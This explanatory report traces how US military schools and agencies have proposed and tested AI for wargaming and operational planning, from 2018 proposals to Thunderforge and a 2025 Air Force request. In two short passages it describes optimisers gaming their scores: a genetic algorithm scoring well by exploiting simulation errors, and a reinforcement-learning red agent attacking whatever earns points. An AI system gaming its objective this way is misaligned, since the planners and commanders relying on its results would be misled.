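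Using games in promotion decisions also changes how people play them. Walters's students often rushed to win the first battles, then found that they could not sustain the campaign, and they learned a good deal from this. An officer whose career depends on the game has reason to avoid that kind of experiment. A school can reduce this problem by keeping practice games separate from graded ones.

### What AI does in the schools

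Marine Corps University has the longest record of experiments described here. It took up wargaming in earnest in 2016, when it founded the Brute Krulak Center. In 2018 it started Sea Dragon, an annual competition in which students play against each other in modern scenarios. The same year it began Project Athena, which collected data from wargame tournaments so that software could learn from human play how to produce courses of action.

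Researchers at the university later worked with the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the department's agency for long-range research, on advisers that would suggest courses of action. They used genetic algorithms with STORM, a simulation of whole campaigns. A genetic algorithm scores many candidate plans in the simulation and keeps the best. It then combines and slightly alters these to make a new set of plans, and repeats the process. Because the simulation determines the scores, a plan can score well by exploiting an error in the simulation.

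In these projects the students' games served both research and teaching, purposes that can conflict, as they did in Millennium Challenge. A tournament rewards whatever wins under its rules, and students playing the adversary may still fight like American majors. Software trained on their moves could learn how the class plays but little about how a Chinese commander would fight.

Since language models became available, the Command and Staff College and the School of Advanced Warfighting have run their own trials. Tracy and Jensen write that the university lets each school decide how to use AI in class, as long as it keeps practical uses in mind. They want students to learn how the models work and which problems they can and cannot solve. Tracy and Jensen describe no common rule on whether a student may ask a model for the next move in a game.

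In another encouraging example, the U.S. Naval War College publicised an AI tool in June 2026 designed to help commanders understand their possible moves and countermoves. Two student majors, Jones and Sanko, built it in one of the college's research groups while completing their staff course. Using AI to build a tool for other people's decisions probably taught them more about AI's weaknesses than using a finished product would have.

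On 30 and 31 July the college held AI workshops for incoming students and then for faculty. Amanda Rosen, one of the organisers, had planned a small meeting for colleagues to compare methods, but 265 people registered. She listed role-play simulations, coding, research and translation among the tasks AI could do, according to the U.S. Naval War College (2026). Several of the faculty talks were about wargaming. The high turnout shows that teachers are interested, but it is little evidence of how many have changed their courses.

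The college's first conference on AI in wargaming, "State of the Field: AI in Analytical Wargaming" (Targeted News Service), followed on 29 and 30 September. The U.S. Naval War College (2026) announced that its subject was analytical games, so it was not mainly about teaching. Separating the two is sensible, because a model's mistakes matter more in analytical games than in a classroom.

At the Army's schools, language models have helped adjudicate games while students still choose the moves. Instructors therefore spend less time consulting tables and rolling dice, which leaves more of the lesson for discussing why students made their choices.

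### More practice, and who does the thinking

The best argument for an AI opponent is that it is always available. Berger wanted repeated practice, but a game between people needs two players who are free at the same time, and often an umpire. Most Marine Corps University students study remotely while working at their bases. A program could play against them at ten in the evening and start again as often as they liked.

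A program playing red could also let a student replay a single decision. A student who lost the tanker in the strait after leaving it without an escort could return to the same position, assign a warship to protect it, and see how the warship's absence affects the game elsewhere. Work and Selva recommended this kind of repetition in 2015. A human opponent would remember the first attempt and would probably tire of the exercise before the student had learned everything from it.

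The advantage is smaller for students in the same building, who can play each other. Rubel has long argued that two-sided games should be the usual method of teaching at every level, from officer candidates to admirals, because repeated competition would produce new ideas. Each game between students gives practice to two people, twice as many as a game against software. War colleges are often short of umpires and of people who know the adversary well enough to coach the red side.

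A program that can play indefinitely may still train officers poorly. If it always attacks the tanker first, the student will learn to guard the tanker and may mistake the program's pattern for a general lesson about war. Schools can reduce this risk by changing the scenario, using several different programs and making students play against people as well. Cohen (2026), in *Don't Hold Your Breath on AI-Driven Wargaming*, doubts that language models can reproduce the strangeness of human players, even if they learn to imitate human decisions. That objection matters most when the game is supposed to prepare an officer for a particular enemy, and less when a beginner only needs an opponent that fights back.

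The military is starting to try AI opponents. In *Military service members to square off against AI in 'Mindgame' tournament*, Harper (2026) reported plans for Marines and other service members to play against an AI, then use a language model to help them review the games.

The main worry about AI in the classroom is that students will let it do the thinking they came to practise. *Emerging Technologies And The Enduring Principles Of War In European Officer Education* warns that soldiers lose the ability to navigate, observe and decide under uncertainty when technology does these things for them over long periods. It compares this loss to the decline of the muscles that once moved our ancestors' ears. The comparison illustrates the worry but is poor evidence for it, because those muscles declined over many generations and a staff course lasts about a year. It also leaves out the possibility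 that a student may never acquire the skill.

The risk is greatest when the AI advises blue, because it can then do some of the thinking the student is meant to practise. If it offers three courses of action that all include an escort for the tanker, the student practises choosing between plans but never has to notice that the tanker was exposed, and may win more often while learning less.

Inexperienced officers are also poorly equipped to catch the adviser's mistakes. At the Army staff college, officers were able to correct their model's low estimate of enemy missile salvos because they already knew roughly how many missiles to expect. A student without that knowledge would have accepted the estimate and planned around it.

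Banning the tools would not solve this, because officers will probably use them in their next posts. Mie Augier and Jamie Porchia argued on CIMSEC in November 2026 that bringing AI into the classroom can help with the problems it creates for learning. In a wargame, the instructor could require students to write down their own plan, and the enemy response they most fear, before they see the model's advice, and then ask them to defend every change they made after reading it. This takes longer than accepting a ready-made plan, but it lets the instructor see the student's reasoning.

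The Joint Chiefs' rule that assessments should resemble real working conditions supports testing officers with AI if their future headquarters will have it. The rule also supports testing them without AI, because a staff that lost its networks, as the blue team did in the joint wargame of October 2020, might have to plan the next move by hand on a map.

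## First proposals to put AI into wargames, 2018 to 2022

In 2018 the Marine Corps was looking for AI to help plan its large wargames. Brigadier General Joseph Shrader, who had headed the command that buys the Corps's equipment, thought wargaming had to get beyond "moving yellow stickies on a map". Military Times' *Marines look for IBM Watson-like artificial intelligence to plan large-scale wargames* (2018) describes an announcement in which the Corps asked companies for ideas in four areas: modelling and simulation, game design, data services and visualisation. Colonel Ross Monta, who managed the programme, wanted to combine these so that senior leaders could test operational plans, develop concepts and decide what to buy.

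The Corps also wanted to run more games. Its wargamers at Quantico could run about 11 a year, and Monta was planning a new centre that could run 20 a year, two of them with 250 participants each.

Colonel Walt Yates, who headed the Corps's training systems command, wanted AI to run simulations as many as 1,000 times so that planners could learn the probability of victory, the likely casualties and the supplies a mission would need. If blue won 60 per cent of 1,000 runs, the margin of error would be about 3 percentage points either way, compared with about 29 points for 11 runs. These margins cover only chance variation between runs, not mistakes in the simulation.

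Yates's idea implied software that plays both blue and red. A computer can repeat a simulation without AI, but every run of a campaign contains decisions, and no staff could make them for both sides a thousand times. With software making the decisions, the thousand runs would be a simulation and not a wargame under the joint definition, but they could still help planners choose which situations to give human players.

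The Corps was working with IBM on another AI tool at the time. According to Defense One's *Marines Turn to Artificial Intelligence to Better Deploy Troops* (2018), the tool was meant to show which battalions and equipment were most ready to deploy and to spot weaknesses years ahead. This planning did not involve an enemy, so it was not wargaming.

The 2018 announcement was a second round of information gathering, and the Corps had not committed to buying anything. The Corps did get its building, the Neller Center at Quantico. The Marine Corps Warfighting Laboratory's *Wargaming Division* counts 31 games run or supported for Force Design since 2019 and describes them as a transition from older methods, in which staff often carried out moves and recorded outcomes by hand. AI arrived more slowly, and an official Marine Corps article written after ChatGPT's release in late 2022 still discussed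 it as part of wargaming's future.

### The Defense Science Board's study

The Defense Science Board, a committee of outside experts that advises the Secretary of Defense, was already studying a similar question. James MacStravic, the department's acting head of acquisition in 2017, had commissioned a task force on gaming, exercising, modelling and simulation. Inside Defense, a trade publication, reported that he wanted it to explore how machine learning and other new technologies could improve these practices. His request, which predated the Marine announcement, was for advice rather than a tool.

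The task force heard briefings from October 2018 to September 2019. The board released the report in the first week of February 2021 (Doubleday, *Advisory board urges Pentagon to harness advanced modeling tools for acquisition*, 2021). One member, John Laird of the University of Michigan, was an AI researcher. The speakers included representatives of Ford, General Motors and several simulation companies, but nobody from a commercial AI laboratory.

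The Defense Science Board's *Gaming, Exercising, Modeling, and Simulation* (2021) covers strategic gaming alongside digital engineering (designing and testing equipment as computer models), training, experiments and exercises, and models of whole campaigns. The task force found good work in isolated places, but too little money, talent and coordination. In particular, it found that the department had no effective way to use what it learned from games and models in decisions about requirements and purchases. Work had made a similar complaint in 2015.

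The task force thought that experimenting with joint concepts had become "a lost art" and that the department rarely used strategic games to study long-term problems. In its 16 recommendations, it assigned the following work to people and software in a wargame's five jobs.

| Job | What the board wanted | Role for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Prepare the scenario | A shared library of terrain, models and behaviours for designers to reuse | None named |
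| Play a side | Senior leaders as players, facing expert red teams | None named |
| Adjudicate | More use of quantitative models in strategic games | None named |
| Record and analyse | Data analytics to produce after-action reports in large numbers | Possible, but not named |
| Repeat many times | Faster and more complete models of whole campaigns | AI and machine learning named |

The board named AI as a cause of progress in training and as a general aid to games and simulations, but it called for AI in only one recommendation, on campaign models. These models simulate a war lasting weeks or months and help the services decide what to buy. The task force found that they handled simultaneous fighting across land, sea, air, space and cyberspace poorly, and that they were too slow for leaders who needed a quick answer. Leaders' confidence in them was mixed.

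It proposed simpler models for quick answers, and a research programme under the department's research chief and DARPA to build a new generation of models with AI. One way to do this is to run an existing campaign model several thousand times with different inputs, then train a second program to predict the results. The second program can predict results for new inputs almost at once, which would solve the problem of speed. But it also learns the first model's mistakes, so if the original underestimates how much fuel a fleet burns, the copy will too. Leaders who distrusted the original would therefore have no good reason to trust the copy.

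The board wanted people to play strategic games. It asked the secretary to have the Office of Net Assessment hold biannual, week-long "path games", which follow the moves and countermoves of rival powers over a long period. The players would include senior leaders, and cabinet-level meetings would discuss simple models based on the results. Software would help by analysing, for example, a rival's financial and communication networks.

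The board's caution about AI players was reasonable in 2019, when most game-playing systems needed a simulator and a clear score, and a long contest between governments has neither. But language models improved greatly between the last listed briefing and the report's release, and the report does not discuss them.

### The commission with Work as vice chair

In 2018, Congress created an advisory body called the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI). Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, was its chairman, and Robert Work was vice chairman. Work's memorandum of February 2015 had not mentioned AI, but five years later the commission he helped lead wanted AI in every major wargame.

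NSCAI set out the idea most fully in its *Second Quarter Recommendations* (July 2020). It wanted the secretary to require plans for including AI in all major exercises, wargames and table-top exercises. Its eight objectives included applying AI to real operational problems, learning how people and machines work together, and collecting data to improve the software.

In most of these objectives, AI is equipment for the players. In the strait game, blue's staff might have a program that combines radar and satellite reports, and the game would show whether they trusted it and what they did when it was wrong. The commission wanted to find out whether such programs would be useful in war. Only one objective concerned the tools of gaming, calling for data that would make virtual exercises more realistic and cheaper.

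RAND had just tried a game of this kind. In *An Experiment in Tactical Wargaming with Platforms Enabled by Artificial Intelligence*, Tarraf, Gilmore and colleagues (2020) included combat vehicles with assumed AI abilities in a tactical ground battle. They concluded that such games could bring soldiers and engineers together to write achievable specifications. AI was again a subject of the game, as in Work's 2015 example of missiles that learn, and people still had to assume how well it would perform.

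The commission also wanted the department's researchers to help design and run the events. Engineers would learn from watching officers use their software, but a laboratory that helps write the scenario can make its program look good. Officials suspected one aerospace contractor of doing this with its weapons. The memorandum doesn't propose a safeguard against this.

The commission proposed drawing money from the Warfighting Lab Incentive Fund, which the department set up in 2016 for field experiments and which was separate from the similarly named fund for wargames. It suggested either creating a special category for AI or making AI one of the main criteria for awards. But by the commission's own account, every proposal needed a plan to turn the experiment into an operational capability, and a program that helps soldiers find targets can meet that condition more easily than one that helps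 a wargame umpire. Extra money for including AI would also tempt designers to add it to games that didn't need it.

The final report, which followed in March 2021, was more urgent and less specific about games. The Cipher Brief, a national security website, quotes its demand that the department "act now to integrate AI" into critical functions, existing systems, exercises and wargames. According to Marine Corps Times' *Wakeup call report calls for massive AI investments to counter China* (2021), the commission wanted the deputy secretary to prioritize AI in major wargames and exercises, along with logistics.

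NSCAI wanted the department to be "AI-ready" by 2025. *AI and Warfare*, the official summary of the relevant chapter, defines this as personnel having basic digital literacy and the infrastructure and software to use AI in training, exercises and operations. It also proposes that NATO look for uses of AI in allied exercises and wargames. The commission expected most military AI to complement people, wanted the human-centred approach to command to remain standard for the foreseeable future, and did not propose replacing wargame players with software.

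The commission's definition of readiness is hard to apply to wargames. One game might use AI to draft the scenario, another might give the players an AI planning aid, and a third might let AI decide every battle. These uses carry different risks, but a count of games "with AI" would not distinguish between them. However, the commission also asked the department to set performance goals for AI by the end of 2021, and those goals could have been different for each use.

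### Which advice the department took

The department acted on some of the advice from both bodies, mostly the parts least related to wargaming. The commission wanted AI teams at each combatant command, and in June 2021 Deputy Secretary Kathleen Hicks announced a programme to send data and AI specialists to all of them. The commission also wanted the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center to speed up AI projects across the department. Marine Corps Times noted that the centre was already preparing for that role. In 2022 the department merged the centre into a new Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office.

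The advice on wargames had much less effect. The Joint Chiefs' 2021 paragraph on wargaming does not mention AI, and in 2023 GAO reported no AI in the Defense Department's games.

The Defense Science Board had its greatest success with digital engineering. A December 2023 instruction made it the normal method for new weapons programmes, although the department had been moving that way since 2018. Indo-Pacific Command also went ahead with a joint training network that the board had supported, but the command had thought of it first.

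The board's other advice on gaming fared worse. It recommended specialty codes for officers who work on games and simulations, but in 2023 GAO found that no service yet had a standard qualification for wargamers. The board also wanted the Office of Net Assessment to host path games, but Hegseth abolished the office in 2025. ARI's *Midway to Milliseconds* calls the department's wargaming infrastructure "stubbornly analog". ARI campaigns for more wargaming of AI, but GAO's findings are consistent with its criticism.

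### The rules that did bind

Three texts from the department's own leaders had more authority than either advisory report. The first, the data strategy of September 2020, set seven goals: data should be visible, accessible, understandable, linked, trustworthy, interoperable and secure. It also treated data for training AI as a valuable asset in its own right. In May 2021 Hicks turned some of this into orders for the department to share data as widely as possible and list it in a common catalogue.

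The strategy covered data in general, but wargame records needed the same treatment. GAO found that they were still scattered and often incomplete by 2023. The department had adopted a policy that would have made AI more useful in wargaming but had not fully applied it to wargames.

In April 2021 the deputy secretary created the Analysis Working Group to coordinate the analysis that supports strategic decisions. The principles of February 2022 then required such analysis, including wargames, to be transparent, robust and well designed. GAO's account of the principles does not mention AI, but an AI-assisted game presented to the secretary would have to meet the same standard as any other.

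These texts, like the joint instructions, contain no general order to use AI as a wargaming tool. Between 2018 and 2022, the proposals to use it that way came from a Marine purchasing office and two advisory bodies. Wargamers could follow these proposals if they had the money and interest.

### What transparency asks of an AI

A sponsor who doubts the result of the missile attack on the red destroyer can look up the 0.3 chance of a hit and ask where it came from. An AI adjudicator trained on earlier games may have no such number. Its judgement depends on millions of learned values, and the sponsor could not work out why the destroyer survived by reading them.

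The sponsor would at least need to know which version of the software decided the result of the attack, what instructions and data it had, and exactly what orders the players gave. The organisers would also have to keep that version, because otherwise nobody could repeat the ruling if the supplier replaced it after the game.

They could then test how the adjudicator behaves. According to the table, eight missiles should put the destroyer out of action about 45 per cent of the time. Suppose an analyst runs the same attack through the AI 200 times and the ship is disabled in 120 of them, or 60 per cent. Luck would almost never produce so large a gap. That result matches a hit chance of about 0.36 per missile. The analyst can also change a detail that shouldn't matter, such as the ship's name, and see whether the results change.

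Software is easier to check than a human umpire in one respect, because an umpire couldn't judge the same attack 200 times without remembering the earlier rulings. But the test works only because there is a table to compare the AI's rulings with. For a cyberattack that no one has tried, the analyst could check whether the AI is consistent but not whether it is right. A human expert's ruling on such an attack couldn't be checked for accuracy either, although the players can question the expert and argue.

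An AI player needs a different check, because there is no correct move to compare its choice with. If a program playing red attacks blue's tanker and its stated reason is that the tanker had no escort, the analyst can replay the position many times with and without an escort. If red attacks the tanker in 90 of 100 plays without the escort and 30 of 100 with it, the escort evidently affects the decision. If red attacks in 90 of 100 plays in both cases, the explanation was wrong. This method can test only the factors that someone thinks to vary.

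The department's ethical principles for AI, adopted in February 2020, require AI to be traceable, meaning that its users understand how it works and can audit its methods and data. The principles apply outside combat as well as in it, so a wargame sponsor could reasonably ask for evidence that an AI used in a game is traceable.

Some developers avoided the problem by giving software a smaller role. In NTSA's *Marine Wargames Blending AI with Human Thinking* (2023), a developer named Mainz rejected "some black box AI" that tells commanders how to win. His company's approach has a person supply the initial strategy. Mainz argued that the military would not trust lives to a black box, and that using one would not make officers better thinkers. He was promoting a product, but Work and Selva had made much the same point about learning in 2015.

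The safest design for an analytic game at the time was probably to keep the table for deciding hits and use AI only for supporting tasks, such as sorting the players' remarks afterwards. Anyone could then check the result that mattered most. But AI would not have helped with questions that no table covers, which are often the reason for holding a game.

### An AI that won every fight

The best-known military game-playing AI of these years came out of DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials, in which eight teams built programs to fly a virtual F-16 in close combat. At the final in August 2020, the winning program, from a small company called Heron Systems, went on to beat an experienced Air Force F-16 pilot in all five fights. The War Zone's *U.S. ‘Not Prepared To Defend Or Compete’ With China On AI* cited the result when the commission published its final report.

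Heron's program had learned by trial and error in simulated fights, a method called reinforcement learning. It was especially good at firing its gun while the two aircraft flew at each other head-on, an attack that Air Force safety rules discourage in training. It also received its opponent's exact position at every moment, information that a real pilot does not have.

The trials showed that a program could outfly a skilled pilot in a narrow contest with a clear score. They were weak evidence about wargames, because the program always knew the other aircraft's position, while red in a wargame has to decide whether to fight at all and may badly misread what blue intends. Davis and Bracken (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence for Wargaming and Modeling*, argued that AI should help players, and the simulated agents in models, understand how an adversary might see a crisis under uncertainty and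 with mistaken beliefs.

The technique behind the 2020 result has since worked outside a simulator. In September 2023 an AI flew a modified F-16 in practice dogfights against a crewed one over California, with safety pilots aboard. The arrival of language models was a greater change for wargames, because they can play an adversary without such training.

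## Generative AI reaches planning and wargaming, 2023 to 2025

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Less than two years later the department was asking companies for software that could draft a war plan and play it out against an enemy. In 2018 Colonel Yates had wanted AI to repeat a simulation a thousand times. A language model could also help with the reading and writing that take up much of a staff's time. Breaking Defense's *AI for war plans* (2025) describes staff officers spending hundreds of hours collecting readiness reports, transport timetables, bridge load limits and stocks of spare parts from incompatible computer systems. Older kinds of AI struggled with the parts of this material that were written in ordinary prose.

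In April 2024 Lieutenant General David Harris, who led the Air Force Futures office, said that wargaming was the first place his office was looking to use generative AI. Instead of playing three turns against an adversary, he hoped to run "thousands of iterations in one turn", for example to compare putting a force in the north with putting it in the south, according to DefenseScoop's *DIU wants to buy generative AI tech for Thunderforge initiative*. Scripted simulations could already repeat a battle many times, but someone had to turn each idea into inputs. A language model might do that from a sentence or two of English.

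### What the policy documents named

The department's general policy on AI did not go nearly as far. The Department of Defense's *Data, Analytics, and Artificial Intelligence Adoption Strategy* (2023), cleared for publication that June, replaced both the 2018 AI strategy and the 2020 data strategy. It lists five results the department wanted from data and AI, including "adaptive force planning and application", but does not explain what that would involve. The strategy does not use the word "wargaming", and it mentions decision support in an example about a user who requests an advanced model and receives a simple dashboard first.

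The strategy applied the same safeguards to every use of AI: the ethical principles of 2020, good data, and testing. The department also expected to manage risk by releasing early versions, learning from users and making improvements within "hours or days". This approach suits a dashboard that tracks spare parts, because someone will soon notice a wrong count. But a war plan isn't put to use until there is a war, so its errors can't be found that way beforehand. The nearest substitute for real use is a wargame or simulation, so software that tests plans has to be sound before it can be used to correct software that writes them.

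On 10 August 2023 Deputy Secretary Hicks created Task Force Lima to study generative AI, which produces text, images and other content. She announced it in the Department of Defense memorandum *Establishment of Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2023). Hicks wrote that the models produced content with a level of detail and "apparent coherence" that had previously required a human author. She told the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) to lead the task force and wanted its lessons to go to the department's council on responsible AI. The memorandum does not mention planning, decision support or wargaming.

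Nextgov's *DOD’s generative AI task force looks for ‘blind spots’* (2024) reported that many of the uses the task force was exploring early that year were routine office tasks, such as summarising email. The task force's public findings came out that December in CDAO's *Task Force Lima Executive Summary* (2024). It saw many possible operational and administrative uses, but warned that the models invented facts, could not explain their answers and had security weaknesses. Methods for testing them were also limited. The task force wanted leaders to use generative AI only where it was well suited, and recommended more pilot projects with embedded test teams. The summary does not name planning or wargaming either.

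The department closed the task force that month and created the AI Rapid Capabilities Cell, which CDAO runs with the Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), an office that buys commercial technology for the military. CDAO's *AI Rapid Capabilities Cell* lists the uses that the task force had identified for pilots. They include operational planning, decision support, logistics, intelligence and weapons testing, but not wargaming. The cell's basic precaution was to pilot each use before expanding it, as the task force had advised.

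In August 2024, four months before the task force's findings came out, DIU asked companies for generative AI that could perform "automated wargaming of courses of action against likely adversary actions". Procurement was ahead of policy, as it had been in 2018 when the Marine Corps sought AI.

### Thunderforge

DIU called the project Thunderforge. In March 2025 it gave the prototype contract to Scale AI, a San Francisco company, which would work with Microsoft and the weapons maker Anduril. The first users were to be Indo-Pacific Command and European Command. DIU did not disclose the price. DIU's aims for the system were "campaign development, theater-wide resource allocation, and strategic assessment" (quoted in Defense One, 2025).

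The contract announcement, which MeriTalk quotes, describes AI agents that simulate wargames and "refine proposed courses of action". *Agentic Warfare*, a paper by Scale AI, which sells AI agents, describes such a system as several agents that each perform a specific task and coordinate with the others. Published descriptions of Thunderforge suggest roughly the following sequence, applied here to the hypothetical strait.

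1. The commander sets the mission and its limits, such as keeping the strait open for ten days without attacking red's mainland.
2. Language models read intelligence reports, readiness reports and fuel records, and extract what matters for the mission.
3. A model drafts several courses of action. Plan A sends all of blue's warships forward, while plan B keeps one back to escort the tanker.
4. Other agents criticise the drafts, each from the point of view of one part of the force. One of them might notice that plan A leaves the tanker exposed.
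5. The system passes each plan to a military simulation, such as DARPA's SAFE-SiM, and runs it many times against possible enemy actions.
6. The system sets out the advantages, disadvantages and risks of each plan. Planners edit the drafts and run them again if they wish, and the commander chooses.

People therefore make the decisions at the beginning and the end, and can intervene in between. Scale AI promised that its tools would be "always under human oversight", but the operators' role would change. In *Thunderforge Brings AI Agents to Wargames*, beSpacific's extract from an IEEE Spectrum article, a company executive says that operators would move from managing a single process ("in the loop") to judging the options that the agents generate ("on the loop").

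Comparing plans in the last step is hard because the better plan can depend on how likely each red action is. Suppose red will probably attack blue's warships but might attack the tanker instead. In the simulation, plan A succeeds 80 per cent of the time against an attack on the warships and 30 per cent against an attack on the tanker. Plan B succeeds 70 per cent and 60 per cent of the time. If red attacks the warships four times in five, plan A is slightly better overall, at 70 per cent to 68. If red attacks them only three times in five, plan B is better, at 66 per cent to 60.

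The ranking changes when the chance of an attack on the warships falls below 75 per cent. More runs would make the four success rates more precise but would not show what red will do. The solicitation asked only for "likely adversary actions", which, read literally, would leave out the attack on the tanker and make plan A look better by 80 to 70.

Even so, automation could fix a weakness in how commands plan. Appleget and his colleagues found that a combatant command with three courses of action plays at most one of the six games that joint doctrine calls for. A system that played all six overnight, even crudely, could show the staff which two to play properly with a human red cell in the morning.

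Under the joint definition, this "automated wargaming" is simulation, although a planner who pauses it to choose blue's next move brings it closer to a wargame. The name matters because officers have learned to expect a wargame to include an opponent who thinks of things they missed, and a simulated red that chooses from a list of likely actions can do little of that.

DIU's programme lead, Bryce Goodman, acknowledged that language models sometimes produce made-up answers that sound confident. A plan that looks convincing might send a warship through Australia, though a simulation with a map would easily catch that error. A wrong fuel figure is more dangerous. If a tanker has a fifth less fuel than the plan assumes, the ships still follow a sensible route, and a simulation that uses the same wrong figure would not reveal the problem.

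Staff officers are supposed to catch such mistakes, and the solicitation called for them to be able to review, modify and compare everything the system produces. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research organisation, objects that a human in the loop "is not always a meaningful mitigation", because there is little reason to expect reviewers to catch every mistake. If a draft contains ten errors and the staff has a 95 per cent chance of catching each one, the chance of missing at least one is about 40 per cent. Human planners make errors too, so the number left in an AI-assisted plan should be compared with the number left in a plan the staff would write without AI in the time they would really have.

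In May 2025, Indo-Pacific Command was about to use the tools in the second half of Pacific Sentry, an annual exercise in which headquarters staffs face a simulated enemy, according to Defense One's *INDOPACOM brings AI to wargaming exercise* (2025). IEEE Spectrum reported that some Thunderforge functions were tested at a tabletop exercise in June.

Pacific Sentry also helps the command's component headquarters get certified as ready for combat. This makes new software awkward to evaluate there, just as training interfered with experimentation at Millennium Challenge in 2002. A staff that needs to pass has little reason to let the software fail, even if the failure would be informative. If the staff passes with the software's help, it is unclear whether it could have passed without it.

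### "Every entity" as an agent

The Air Force approached the subject through force design. On 23 November 2025, Air Force Futures published a request for information, asking companies what they could supply without committing the government to buy anything. The U.S. Air Force's *RFI* (2025) promises a "revolutionary shift" from manual games to digital ones with a more scientific method. The office complained that it could not answer important questions about capabilities, courses of action or costs because its tools were outdated, disconnected from one another and tied to particular vendors.

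Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Wants to Transform Its Wargames with AI* describes the Air Force's request as part of the push for better wargames that began with Work's memorandum. The request differs from the memorandum most on who plays the games.

| Job | Work and Selva in 2015 | Air Force request in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Prepare the scenario | No role for software named | One interface for planners, connected to existing simulations |
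| Play a side | People | People or teams against AI agents, or agents against each other |
| Adjudicate | Expert opinion and the best available analysis | Physics-based simulation, with a full log and a way for people to override it |
| Record and analyse | Reports in a shared repository | Language models that transcribe discussions and label the speakers |
| Repeat many times | Players retry a difficult step until they solve it | Simulation at up to 10,000 times real speed |

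The phrase "every entity" in the Air Force request refers to agent-based simulation, not a language model in every aircraft and fuel truck. In this older technique, each ship, aircraft or unit reacts to events by itself instead of following a central script. A fuel truck could follow a few simple rules, such as driving to the base, waiting if the road is closed and turning back if nobody answers the radio. The method is good at showing how problems spread. If red jams the radios, the trucks turn back, the aircraft run short of fuel and blue flies fewer missions, although no programmer wrote a rule connecting jamming with the number of missions.

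The Air Force wanted a different kind of software to make the enemy's decisions. Agents trained by reinforcement learning, the method behind the winning program in the AlphaDogfight Trials, would simulate "realistic adversary behavior". Reinforcement learning trains a program to get a high score, but what scores well is not always realistic. If red earns points for sinking ships, it will attack the tanker even when a real admiral has orders not to widen the war. Developers could subtract points for widening the war, but someone would have to decide how many, which means deciding how much risk Beijing would accept. Analysts disagree about this, and a single penalty would hide their disagreement.

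The request included smaller tasks for language models, which would put a chosen course of action into the standard format for orders and transcribe the players' discussions for later analysis. A person can check both results fairly easily.

At 10,000 times real speed, a 30-day campaign would take a little over four minutes, and a thousand such campaigns, run one after another, would take three days. The request also mentions showing commanders results from "millions of possible branches". If each branch needed a full run, a million would take about eight years on one such system, or three days on a thousand of them. Branches that share an opening would take less time, but the Air Force would still need a great deal of computing power or a much simpler model of the war.

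At nine seconds per simulated day, the simulation runs too fast for a commander to make decisions, so the request has it pause at "key inflection points" and show the commander the possible outcomes. This is sensible as long as the software recognises the important moments. In the strait game, the decisive moment came when blue left the tanker without an escort, before anything had happened to it. A program that looked for sudden changes in losses would probably pause after red sank the tanker, when the commander could do little about it.

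The Air Force still wanted a mode with a human in the loop, "for observing cognitive friction and improvisation", alongside one with a human on the loop for exploring many possibilities at scale. Work and Selva had valued human players for much the same reason, but they thought a wargame required human decisions, while the Air Force treated human play as one setting among several. When agents play both sides, no officer learns from a mistake, and the red side's behavior depends on what the developers rewarded.

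The settings could work well together. Agents could play thousands of campaigns and find the few in which a small change made a large difference, and people could then play those. DefenseScoop's *Air Force aiming to turbocharge wargaming with AI* (2025) repeats the usual complaints that traditional games are slow, expensive and hard to replicate, and this arrangement would help with all three. It would do harm if the thousands of cheap results led the Air Force to stop paying for the expensive games with human players.

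The request did not lead directly to a purchase. In April 2026 the Air Force told companies that it did not intend to ask for proposals, though WarMatrix, the system named in the request, had been used in its first wargame the month before.

### One tool, two standards of proof

The Air Force asked for a wargaming and force design system that would weigh the cost of new capabilities against risk across thousands of scenarios. It also wanted the system to rank courses of action, check whether a deployment schedule was feasible, and help write tasking orders, which tell units what missions to carry out. A staff planning a real operation needs the same functions, and Thunderforge was meant to supply some of them. Bob Stephenson, Indo-Pacific Command's director of requirements and resources, told Defense One that the command was using a language model to assess courses of action and eventually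 wanted it to help staff understand "what's going on in the fight".

In 2026 the Defense Innovation Unit advertised for "Joint Simulation and Wargaming" technology. Its solicitation, *All Players*, describes the problem as the department's inability to rehearse and validate operational plans at the necessary scale. Much of the solicitation is about cockpit simulators, but they would be used to rehearse real plans.

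Wargamers and planners have good reasons to share software. A game set in 2035 and a plan for next week may need the same map, many of the same ships and the same physics, and building these twice wastes money. Planners who had used a system in wargames would also know its faults before a crisis.

Evidence that justifies using a tool to design a future force may not justify using it to plan an imminent operation. Force designers want ideas worth investigating. If the software suggests ten and nine are useless, the tenth may still be worth the effort, because later games, simulations and live trials will eliminate the rest. A commander who has to act next week has no time for later trials. Suppose each test independently misses 30 per cent of fatal flaws. Five tests would all miss a given flaw only about 0.2 per cent of the time, but a staff with time for one test would miss it 30 per cent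 of the time.

The plan for next week is easier to check in other ways, because its planners can count the fuel, look up which ships are in port and compare the simulation with recent exercises. Nobody can do that for a missile that doesn't exist. The designer of a 2035 game might reasonably give a new missile a 0.4 chance of hitting, to see what difference it makes. If a planner reuses that scenario and forgets to restore today's figure of 0.3, the plan will overstate the chance that eight missiles disable the red destroyer, giving 68 per cent when the true figure is about 45 per cent.

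The department could use its existing accreditation procedure for military simulations, in which an official certifies that a model and its data are good enough for a particular use. The 2023 strategy also envisaged verifying, validating and accrediting commercial AI models before customising them for military use. A system accredited for comparing future forces should need a separate accreditation, with current data, before a command relies on it for a real operation.

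The certificate would also have to name the language model inside the system. By March 2026 Indo-Pacific Command, which had relied heavily on Anthropic's models, was adjusting to the administration's ban on the company's AI tools. Defense One's *INDOPACOM was all in on Anthropic. Now it’s working to adjust* (2026) reports that the command was trying to become "model-neutral". Being able to swap models protects a command if it loses a supplier, but a new model may draft different plans and make different mistakes, so the old test results would no longer apply.

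Merging the planning and wargaming tools could also weaken the wargame as a check on the plan. A separate red cell may notice what the planners overlooked, but if the same model drafts the plan, plays red and summarises the results, the same error can affect all three. For example, if the model gives too little weight to tankers, the plan will leave them without an escort and red will not attack them, so the games will not expose the weakness. Losey (2026), in *How AI Will Change the Way the Air Force Does Wargames*, reported that the Air Force planned to use its tools for exploring blue's courses of action to explore red's as well. Using a different company's model for red would reduce the risk, though models trained on much the same text may share some of the same errors. For a plan that a command might carry out, a human red cell that has not seen the software's analysis would be a better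 check, even if it has time for only one game.

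## The 2026 AI strategy and its use in wargaming and planning

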